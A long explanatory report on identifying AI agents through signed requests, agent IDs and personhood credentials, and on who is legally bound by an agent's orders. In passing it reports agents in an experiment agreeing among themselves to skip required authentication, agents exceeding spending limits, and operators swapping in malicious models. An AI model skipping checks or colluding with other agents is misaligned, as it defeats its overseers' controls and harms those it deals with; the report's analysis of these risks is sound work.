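
### What a valid signature proves

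A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching one on the hospital's list signed those parts of the request. Only whoever controls the domain can publish a list there, so the supplier can also conclude that the domain's owner vouches for the key. The supplier must still confirm by other means that the domain belongs to the hospital, because a fraudster could register hospital-orders.example, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major write that a signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether it is benign or whether the request is authorised. They designed the protocol for honest programs whose operators want sites to recognise them.

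A signature doesn't show which model ran, either. The hospital could replace its model and the supplier would see no difference. The signature also doesn't prove that an agent wrote the order, since an employee with access to the key could write one by hand and sign it. The supplier needs other tools, such as delegation tokens, for proof of permission.

If the hospital rents its agent, the software firm that runs it will normally sign with its own key. The supplier then learns which firm runs the agent but not which of the firm's customers wants the gloves. This is still useful for attribution, because the firm can look up the customer in its records.

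### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all the web requests it sends, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with a single key for the whole service. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

Google is more cautious. Its *Changelog* shows that it added an agent called Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026 and instructions for checking signatures in May. It signs only some of that agent's requests, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses too. Google also suggests that a busy site can answer a request first, check the signature afterwards, and penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. This works for a news page, but a supplier would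 want to check the signature before shipping goods.

Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites behind its network, and the hosting company Vercel and the shop platform Shopify have added support for them. In October 2025 Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build payment schemes for agents that use the same technology. Companies between the agent and the website therefore do most of the checking, and most web requests still carry no signature.

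### Identifiers for individual agents

A web address identifies whoever publishes the keys. If a firm runs ten thousand agents from one address, the supplier may also want to know which one placed the order.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. Instances of the same system can behave very differently because their users give them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The paper compares an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance record.

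Each ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that names the system and then the instance, so the hospital's might be "purchasing-agent-3:session-871". The attributes are any information that helps others decide how to deal with the instance. They might include the deployer's name, test results, past incidents, and links to the instances that created it or that it created. Different readers could see different attributes, so that only the authorities learn who the user is.

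Someone could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing tools (encryption, signatures, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each message) can prevent all three attacks. These tools can't ensure that the attributes listed in an ID are accurate or up to date. The researchers found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes the system's risks and tests.

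Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has each of them make scam calls. If the phone company stores each calling agent's ID, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through IP addresses anyway, only more slowly. A scammer would also choose AI companies that don't issue IDs, so the scheme depends on phone companies asking for them. They recommend limited trials in services that move money or contact people, where agents without an ID would get slower service but keep their access.

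Companies and governments have since begun to build parts of this. Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity, tied to the environment where it runs. In 2026 China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee is working on codes for both agent software and individual instances of it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes three standards for registering, finding and checking agents on a blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls.

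*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no standard that covers an agent from registration to accountability. Commercial products use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities to vouch for agents. The supplier's software may therefore not recognise an identity that works within the hospital's cloud.

### What stays the same when an agent changes

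An agent's operator can copy it in seconds or replace the model that makes its decisions. This makes an agent harder to identify than an aircraft, which nobody can copy and which keeps its tail number when a mechanic replaces an engine. If the supplier approves the hospital's agent in spring and the hospital installs a new model in autumn, it is unclear whether the approval still holds.

| Change | Identifier under the rules of Chan and colleagues | Address in a Web Bot Auth signature |
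|---|---|---|
| The agent resumes from its saved history | Same | Same |
| Someone copies it and both copies continue | A separate one for each, linked to the original | Same if both use the operator's keys |
| The operator merges two agents | A new one, linked to both | Same if the operator's keys sign |
| The operator retrains or replaces the model | A new system identifier | Same |
| The agent starts sub-agents | One for each, linked to the parent | Same only if they use the operator's keys |

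These rules depend on the deployer noticing the change. A user could paste an old conversation into a new session, and the deployer would treat the result as an unrelated instance.

The two schemes serve different purposes. A stable address suits a supplier that wants to send a bill or a complaint, because the hospital should be as responsible after a change of model as before. But if the supplier wants to know whether the agent will misread a price list, the old model's test results are poor evidence about the new one. An agent therefore needs both a stable name and a dated record of its model, instructions and tools, which someone should check again after each change. The record would also show an auditor which version placed the order.

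Some agents change constantly because they learn from their work. *Governable Individuals* (2026) warns that a registered name then "outlives the substrate it named". Because these agents have no distinct update to prompt a new check, the operator would have to schedule checks or run one whenever the agent's behaviour shifts noticeably.

If a hospital moves its agent to a new server and forgets to switch off the old copy, both copies may order the same gloves. Both have the same memories and would answer any question about their identity in the same way. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that a copy should count as the continuation of the original agent only if an authorised handover promotes it, and that the promotion should happen at a single point in the handover. Any other copy would be a replica or a descendant, with whatever authority its owner gave it.

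A signature does not always show which sub-agent acted. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China in which each agent has a key linked to a person. Sub-agents that use the same tool server as their parent inherit its key, so their signatures are indistinguishable from the parent's. An investigator can trace an action to the group and to the person behind it, but not to the sub-agent that took it. Giving every sub-agent its own key would solve this, but some exist only briefly, and the Singapore report describes lasting credentials as impractical for them. These sub-agents need credentials that expire when their task ends.

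### Keys, software evidence and behaviour

An agent's name is useful only if something ties it to the running program. The simplest way to do this is with a key, which the operator can check in a fraction of a second and which works for any model. In Web Bot Auth, an agent keeps its name when its key changes because the address stays the same. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) instead uses the hash of an agent's public key as its identifier, so a new key produces a new identifier, and the design does not cover replacing keys.

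A key's weakness is that it stays valid no matter what software uses it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

Evidence about the software could expose the swap. A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, changes whenever the model changes. But a hash in an agent's file shows only which model someone claims the agent is running. The hash also doesn't cover the agent's instructions or tools, and it is the same for every copy of the model. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs in data centres, checks properties of the running process before it issues a short-lived certificate. This confirms which software package is running, but not which model is inside or what the model will do next. Some processors can sign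 a statement of what they have loaded, which is stronger evidence. Ramil and colleagues don't include such hardware in their framework, so that the framework can run on ordinary machines.

They add a check on behaviour instead. Their framework compares an agent's performance with what its declared model should produce, so it might catch a swap even if an attacker had taken over the body that issues identities. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. A test strict enough to catch a careful impostor would therefore also flag honest agents. Nor can a check on behaviour distinguish two copies of the same agent. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay true to a declared identity when their model changes, expressly does not offer its results as proof of who is behind two runs.

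A key is enough for the hospital's order, provided the hospital accepts responsibility for anything signed with it. Evidence about the software matters more when the supplier has approved an agent based on tests. A behaviour check is best used to alert someone to look more closely.

### The Singapore principle and NIST's project

The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in May 2026. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and the second is "traceable identity". Agents should carry proof, which others can verify, of who authorised them and for what. The report divides the work as follows:

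- Deployers set the rules on identity for their agents, manage the credentials and renew the checks when an agent or its model changes.
- Cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that a stolen one is useless elsewhere.
- Organisations decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged off. Its credentials might expire, pass to someone else or need new approval.

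If a hospital's buyer has an agent start a month-long search for cheaper gloves and then changes jobs, somebody has to decide whose authority the agent is using. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is most useful for assigning such tasks to particular parties, but it describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and obliges nobody to do them. It recommends combining delegated authority, signatures and records kept by the infrastructure rather than relying on one technology.

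The cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the paper in April 2026, it named five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation. A hospital could use it to draw up questions for its software firm, but not to check the answers. NIST also began a wider initiative on standards for agents in February.

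### Stolen and shared keys

Whoever steals the hospital's private key can sign orders as the hospital. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The hospital can only remove it from its published list, and each website will keep accepting the key until its stored copy of the list expires. In Meunier and Major's sample list, copies last 86,400 seconds, so a thief could use the key for a full day. Short expiry times on signatures limit the reuse of an intercepted request, but they don't stop a thief from making new signatures with the key. The hospital should therefore also phone its main suppliers to warn them.

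*Agent Authenticator* (2026) adapts passkeys, the log-in keys that people store on a phone or computer, for use by agents. Agents now mostly hold secrets that a thief can copy, behind controls that "the agent itself can be talked out of". In the proposed design, the key stays in hardware, which makes it much harder to steal, and trusted software chooses which service the key is for. An attacker could still trick the agent into requesting a harmful order, so the design also allows for human approval of individual actions.

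Many agents share a key from the start, so often nobody needs to steal one. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to a service. Only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If five agents at the hospital share one key and one of them orders the wrong drug, the supplier can't tell from its log which one did.

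A platform that signs for all its customers creates the same problem on a larger scale. A site that wants to block one abusive customer may have to block the platform's honest customers too. Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Such an ID also creates a privacy risk. Chan and colleagues warn that sites could use agents' IDs to track people across the web, as they do with cookies, and a long-running agent reveals a lot about its user's preferences.

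### Agents that never sign

Signing is voluntary, so a malicious agent can leave the signature out. Perplexity declined to identify its Comet agent to Amazon, which shows that a well-known company may also prefer its agent to pass as an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A site can require a signature, but if it requires one from everyone, it will turn away its human visitors.

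The supplier is in a better position than a public website because it can agree with the hospital in advance that every order will be signed. For unidentified visitors, the slower service that Chan and colleagues suggest is a fair compromise, since it hampers a program that requests thousands of pages but barely affects a person who reads a few.

Agents may also fail to check each other's identity. *Toward Web 4.0* mentions an experiment in which agents built on language models were supposed to authenticate each other before working together, but occasionally agreed not to. The hospital should have ordinary software do the check before the model sees the message, so that the model can't skip it.

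### Who decides which agents to trust

An agent can use Web Bot Auth without anyone's approval. Any server can fetch the agent's key and check its signature, even if they have had no earlier contact. But a valid signature doesn't show that the agent is harmless. A small shop can't investigate every unfamiliar domain, so it leaves this to the company that filters its traffic, which uses its own list to decide which agents to admit.

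Cloudflare keeps the best-known list of "signed agents". Its *The age of agents* says that a signed agent must generally take its directions from an end user, sign its requests with signatures that Cloudflare validates, and follow Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators must apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes them if their traffic drops off. It accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but also calls it gatekeeping. A hospital's agent that visits a supplier's website ten times a week could fail the volume test even if the hospital runs it carefully.

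Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in identifying agents. In July 2025, on the day it added signatures to its verified bots programme, it began testing a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers for access, and a site has to identify a crawler to bill it. Cloudflare's influence is growing. Google, Shopify and browser makers are backing PACT, another of its protocols for trust in AI agents, as Montti reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (2026). In November 2026 Rijo reported that a new coalition was taking agent identity to the IETF without naming its members, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whose interests it represents.

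Identity checks could do the most harm to people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues feared that services would lock these people out or push them towards a large provider. They suggested copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automated the certificates websites need for secure connections. An equivalent for agents could cheaply confirm that an operator controls a domain, but not that the operator behaves well. Companies that keep lists of trusted agents could also publish their criteria and let operators appeal. The supplier can check the hospital's signatures on its own server without waiting for any of this, if it writes the address of the hospital's key into their contract.

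## Proving that the other party is human

Notices, watermarks and signed web requests work only if whoever runs the agent cooperates. A fraudster can download an open model and delete the watermarking function from its code. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, add that automated accounts which only repost real people's opinions produce no AI-generated content to mark.

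Proof of personhood requires people to carry credentials showing that they are human, instead of requiring AI agents to carry labels. A party without a credential is not presumed to be human, so a dishonest operator gains nothing by leaving the label off its agent. It would have to obtain a credential for the agent to pass as human.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations refuse unregistered agents by default, just as they decline customers whose identity they haven't verified. But an unregistered agent could pose as a human customer, so the rule works only if human customers have to prove that they are human.

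### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential proves that its holder is human without revealing who they are. The 2024 proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. If AI systems could break a particular cryptographic method, issuers would have to replace it.

Suppose that r/changemyview, the forum in the Zurich experiment, had admitted only people with such a credential. Joining would work roughly as follows:

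1. The applicant gives an issuer, such as a government, evidence of being a person. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before.
2. The applicant's phone generates a key pair. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys, and the private key stays on the phone.
3. When the holder joins the forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that the phone holds the private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
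4. The phone also sends a nullifier, a string computed from the private key and the forum's name.
5. The forum stores the nullifier. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same string and the forum can refuse.

In its simplest form, the nullifier is a hash, n = H(k, s), where k is the private key and s is the name of the service. The same k and s always give the same n, so the forum can count one person's accounts. Another service has a different s, so it receives a string that looks unrelated. Neither service can work back from n to k, so even if they pooled their records with each other and the issuer, the credential would not reveal that one person uses both. The proof must also show that the phone computed n correctly, or the holder could invent a new n for each account. Services may still recognise a visitor by other means, such as an email address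 used on both sites.

The Zurich team ran dozens of accounts and would have needed dozens of credentials. But a team member could still have posted AI-written comments from one verified account.

Issuers can check applicants against official documents, and many passports contain a chip with signed data that software can read. Iris and fingerprint scans work even for people without documents. In a "web of trust", existing members vouch for new ones. Vouching can show that someone exists, but it is poor evidence that they haven't already joined through another circle of friends.

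Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire or need regular renewal, so that stolen ones become useless. Expiry helps too when someone loses a phone. An issuer that keeps no link between people and their credentials protects privacy best, but it cannot tell which credential to cancel. If credentials expire quickly, the owner can wait for the old one to lapse.

### The systems in use

World, formerly Worldcoin, is by far the largest system and was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their irises. According to INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, the Orb turns the scan into a 12,800-digit code, and the person receives cryptocurrency as a reward.

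About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* gives a company figure of more than 18 million, up from 12 million a year earlier, and 150 million uses, about eight per person. If World keeps adding 6 million people a year, it will need more than 160 years to reach its goal of a billion users.

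Larger user figures for World usually include people who have only installed its app. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported that in April 2025 more than half of World's 26 million ID holders had never had an iris scan. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*, named after World's developer, lists nearly 40 million app users and just over 17 million verified people for January 2026. World opened its ID app to users in more than 150 countries in October, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. World also offers a "Selfie Check" for less sensitive uses. It is easier to pass, but AI tools can now fake convincing selfies.

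Other systems are much smaller. According to Adler and colleagues, Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022 and Idena had several thousand. They also mention that the government of British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

No website open to the public can yet treat a missing credential as a sign of a machine, because more than 99% of human visitors in North America would lack one. An employer can rely more on the credential because it can enrol its own staff. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting World's system and will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff.

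### A credential can change hands

A credential shows that a human enrolled, but not that a human is acting now. The holder can sell it, lend it, or log in and let an agent take over. Cryptography can't detect this, because the proof comes from a genuine key.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limits. People there would verify accounts for money and pass them to bots, much as workers today solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent each. Many credential holders will also hand verified accounts to bots for convenience. Someone might verify a dating profile and then have an agent write the messages. The site might notice that the account is active at all hours, but the credential was supposed to make guessing from behaviour unnecessary.

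One remedy is to limit how much each credential can do. If a site allows three accounts per credential, a farm that wants 900 verified accounts needs 300 credentials instead of one. If the site accepts three issuers and each person can enrol with all of them, the farm can get those credentials from 100 people. Adler and colleagues accept this weaker limit because having several issuers gives people a choice, and because someone with only a few credentials to sell will ask a higher price for each.

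Limits do little against a fraudster who phones the supplier's clerk once to redirect a delivery, because the fraudster needs only one borrowed credential. They also make accidental rule-breaking more serious, because a site that suspends someone for it can keep that person from returning under a new account.

A second remedy is to check repeatedly that the holder is present. In Zoom's version, software on the user's device compares live video with the Orb enrolment and a stored selfie. A badge then marks the participant as human. According to Biometric Update, hosts can keep people in a waiting room until they pass, and participants can request a check during a call. The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026) links the feature to frauds such as the deepfake scam that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

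A lent credential is of little use here, because the lender's face has to appear on camera. But a real person can read out an agent's words and keep the badge. The check also requires a camera, interrupts people, and cannot establish who wrote an email. If people get used to frequent checks, a dishonest site could more easily trick them into uploading a passport photo to "renew" their credential. The supplier might reasonably demand a check when someone asks to change the hospital's bank details, but not for every order of gloves.

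The third remedy is a separate credential for agents that act for a verified human. World released a test version, AgentKit, in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as a way to delegate a World ID to an agent. Unchained explains that the user connects their proof to an online tool, generates a key and links the agent to it. A site can then confirm that a unique human is behind the agent.

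This gives honest users a way to send an agent without passing it off as themselves. Sites can also count all of one person's agents together. That matters because, as *Toward Web 4.0* observes, copying an agent costs almost nothing, so the number of agents has no natural limit, unlike the number of people.

An individual has to vouch for the agent personally, which suits consumers better than institutions. A hospital can't have its iris scanned, so its purchasing agent would depend on an employee's own credential. If the agent misbehaved, sites might suspend that employee, who could then lose the ability to verify other agents there. The supplier would still not know that the agent works for the hospital or is allowed to spend €4,200. The person vouching also stays anonymous, so MJ Rathbun's victim would still not have known whom to sue. World is working with the software companies Okta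 and Vercel on a narrower check that a human approved a particular action, which would be more useful for an order.

A human sponsor can also die while the agent keeps running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a hypothetical standard under which every agent must have a human owner, who names an heir. The heir could be another agent unless the standard requires proof of personhood, and agents might learn to pass that check.

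### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Regulators have mostly objected to how World handles biometric data. Fortune (2025) lists investigations in Germany and Argentina and bans in Spain and Hong Kong. Spain's data protection authority issued a formal warning in February 2026. The company says that it stores no personal or biometric data, that the verification information stays on the holder's phone, and that anyone can inspect its code.

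This reply is only partly convincing. To check whether an applicant has enrolled before, the system must compare the new iris with data derived from earlier ones. Nusca reports that World can encrypt this data so that its own staff cannot read it, but the data must still exist somewhere, and nobody can replace an iris if the protection fails. Adler and colleagues add that publishing a device's design does not fully prove that the devices in use are free of hidden access.

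A personhood credential need not involve biometrics. It can rely on government documents instead, but a state might force services to hand over their records. The nullifiers are designed to be useless for tracing people even then. Splitting identity records between separate bodies, as China does, is another way to limit what each body knows. People who don't understand the cryptography may still be afraid to speak freely, and readers may dismiss posts from anyone who chooses not to verify.

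Exclusion is harder to solve with engineering. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues recommend fallback procedures, several kinds of issuer, and keeping the credential optional for basic services. They also note that credentials could open some services to people now shut out because they lack a digital identity. But even an optional credential puts people without one at a disadvantage if a site shows verified users first and hides everyone else.

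An issuer can decide whom to enrol and which services to support, and it could secretly issue false credentials to itself. The proposed safeguards are audits, open code, competition between issuers and perhaps a consortium like ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. Competition is weak for now, because one system has enrolled millions of people and the others only thousands. According to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026), the World Foundation raised the money in July 2026 by selling its own cryptocurrency. Its backers therefore have a stake in the cryptocurrency's price as well as in honest enrolment. Altman also leads OpenAI, whose models make the problem worse. Adler and two co-authors worked there when they wrote their proposal, though they state in it that they endorse no particular system.

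Holders also depend on an issuer's legal position. The identity company Yoti stopped offering its app in Spain on 10 September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Existing users kept the app but stopped receiving updates. A court could restore the listing on appeal, but these users have no part in the appeal.

### People wrongly taken for machines

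Adler and colleagues imagine a man called Bob, who lost his fluent speech after a medical incident and now makes phone calls with an AI version of his own voice. Companies that filter out synthetic voices to stop scams keep flagging him, even though a real person is calling. A personhood credential could help Bob because it verifies the person rather than the voice, provided that the company's phone line accepts one.

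If services presume that callers without a credential are machines, many more people will be in Bob's position. Suppose a clinic receives 900 calls from people and 100 from machines, and no machine has a credential. If 90% of the people have one, refusing callers without one stops the 100 machines but also turns away 90 people. If only half of the people have one, it turns away 450 of them.

These figures also weaken an argument Adler and colleagues make about agents. They expect trustworthy principals to verify their agents even when this is voluntary, so that being unverified becomes a bad sign. The reasoning comes from economic models in which honest parties can easily prove what they are. Until most honest parties can do so, a missing credential is poor evidence of bad intentions, whether the other party is an agent or a person.

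Someone wrongly classed as a machine may miss an appointment, lose an account or have their comments removed. Complaining may not help if the complaints line uses the same filter. A service should therefore offer another kind of check when a credential is missing, such as calling back on a number it already has or letting the person come to a counter. Staff should also be able to overrule the software. If the supplier's clerk suspects that the hospital's buyer is a machine, the clerk can ring the hospital's switchboard and ask for the buyer. The call takes a few minutes and also lets the clerk ask whether the hospital placed the order.

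## Who is legally bound by what an agent does

The supplier's clerk may ring the hospital and learn that its AI agent placed the order but that nobody there wanted the goods. The clerk then knows where the order came from, but not whether the hospital has to pay. Lawyers settled this question long ago for human representatives, and courts and legislatures are now working out how much of the answer applies to AI agents.

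### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency deals with people who act for others. Suppose the hospital employs a human buyer and tells her to order supplies for up to €5,000 at a time. She has actual authority to place these orders and to take any unstated steps the job requires, such as agreeing a delivery date. When she stays within that authority, the contract is between the hospital and the supplier.

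If she orders goods for €7,000, she has no actual authority, but the hospital may still have to pay because of apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. A hospital creates that belief if it calls its buyer "head of purchasing" and has paid for similar orders without complaint. The buyer's own assurance would not be enough, because otherwise anyone could commit a hospital's money by claiming to work there. A supplier who knows about the limit cannot rely on apparent authority.

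The hospital can also ratify the order, which means accepting it afterwards. If it refuses and the buyer had no apparent authority, the supplier can normally claim its loss from her personally under US law, unless the supplier knew she was exceeding her powers.

### Why an AI system is not a legal agent

In law, an agent must be a person (a human being or an organisation) who agrees to act for the principal and under its control. A program cannot agree to anything in the legal sense, and it has no money to pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, therefore classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the passage begins with "at present", which allows for a different rule later.

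On this view the hospital's AI agent is more like a fax machine than a human buyer, and the order is the hospital's own statement. Courts can still borrow ideas from agency law. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares the customer's position to apparent authority. The more a company presents a chatbot as an official channel, the more likely a court is to hold the company to what it says. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* would apply apparent authority to chatbots directly, so that businesses that replace staff with software bear the cost of its mistakes.

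The two approaches differ most when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. If the agent is treated as a tool, the hospital itself has placed the €7,000 order and is bound by it unless it has a legal reason to escape, such as a mistake that the supplier should have noticed. If the agent is treated like a human buyer, the supplier has to show that the hospital made the agent look authorised. A supplier that fails to show this has nobody else to claim from, because the program cannot pay. That is a good reason to treat the agent as a tool when the supplier had no warning.

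### The statutes on automated contracts

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review, though this doesn't make the program a legal agent. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, so the hospital's order can be valid whether the supplier's software or its clerk accepts it.

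Another section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and a working security procedure, such as a digital signature, can help prove this. The Act leaves most other questions to ordinary contract law. It stops the hospital from arguing that no human decided to buy, but it has no special rule for a program that exceeds its instructions. Its rule on errors can help a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, but it gives the machine's owner no similar right.

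The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). The Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose" (UNCITRAL, 2024). The hospital cannot disown an order merely because the result was unexpected.

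"Attribution" has a narrower meaning here than in computer security. UNCITRAL explains in its guide that Article 7 links an output to a person rather than to the system. Whether the message came from the hospital's system and what legal consequences follow are separate questions. To identify the user, a court would look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, and what the parties had done before. For a rented agent, these factors point to the hospital rather than the software firm, although the hospital may have a claim against the firm.

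Article 8 deals with unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The user of the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

States can leave this article out because some drafters feared it would interfere with national rules on mistake. The drafters also considered giving guidance on what a party "intends" or "knows" when a machine acts for it, but left that to judges.

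The EU has no general contract code, so who is bound by an agent's acts depends largely on national law. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes the usual position, in which an AI agent has no legal personality and is a means of expressing its user's will. Its acts bind the user within the authority the user gave it. Acts beyond that authority generally do not bind the user unless there was apparent authority, and a supplier that knows of an abuse cannot benefit from it.

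This description combines the two approaches. Calling the agent a means of expression treats it as a tool, but the limits on its authority come from the law on representatives. If a court treated the agent as a representative, the supplier of the €7,000 order would have to prove that the agent appeared to have authority. If the hospital has to pay, Rida would have it seek to recover the money from the tool's provider. The hospital would probably have to rely on its contract with that provider, because the EU's new product liability rules cover software but compensate only individuals.

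### Companies that blamed the chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,640.36 in total, applied within the 90 days and was refused.

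In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It rejected the defence, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

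The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It did not decide that chatbots can make binding promises, although people often cite the case as proof that they can. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms that it said protected it. The case is more useful for its finding that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable even though both sides accepted that he was not chatting with an employee.

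German courts reached similar results in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two doctors responsible after their company's chatbot falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. Another German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries. It rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

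A Chinese case had the opposite outcome. A chatbot invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, and promised a user named Liang compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued the chatbot's developer. Sixth Tone reports that in January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI system cannot make legally binding declarations by itself and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG.

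The results can be reconciled by looking at what each company had presented its chatbot as able to do. The developer had offered a general chatbot and had not suggested that it could hand out the company's money. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about fares. The hospital goes further than either by giving its AI agent the job of placing orders, so it could hardly claim afterwards that it had never authorised the agent to declare anything.

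The Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity's shopping agent also treated the agent as a tool and its user as the person who acted. But ZwillGen notes that the judges left open whether a developer could control another agent closely enough to be the one gaining access, so "whoever uses the tool" may not always be the customer.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that others share the fault. The law would not have revealed who operated MJ Rathbun, but it would prevent a known operator from blaming the agent alone.

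### Three orders from the hospital

These rules give the following likely answers for the hospital's agent, which has a limit of €5,000 per order.

| Order | Ordinary US contract law | UNCITRAL's Model Law | European rules on representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,200 | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| €7,000, and the supplier knows the limit | Probably not binding | Supplier probably cannot rely on it, if the state has adopted Article 8 | Not binding unless the hospital ratifies it |
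| €7,000, and the supplier does not know the limit | Probably binding | Binding | Binding if the hospital made the agent look authorised |

The order for €4,200 is straightforward because the hospital wanted its agent to place such orders. It does not matter that no employee saw this one. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that courts need only ask whether the principal's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to consent, not whether a machine has intentions.

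If the supplier knows the limit, it also knows that an order for €7,000 is probably an error, so it should ring the hospital before shipping anything. Article 8 may not help the hospital, because the hospital must show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. That would be difficult if its agent had overspent twice before and nobody had fixed the problem. If the hospital had paid for those orders without protest, the supplier could also argue that the limit no longer meant much.

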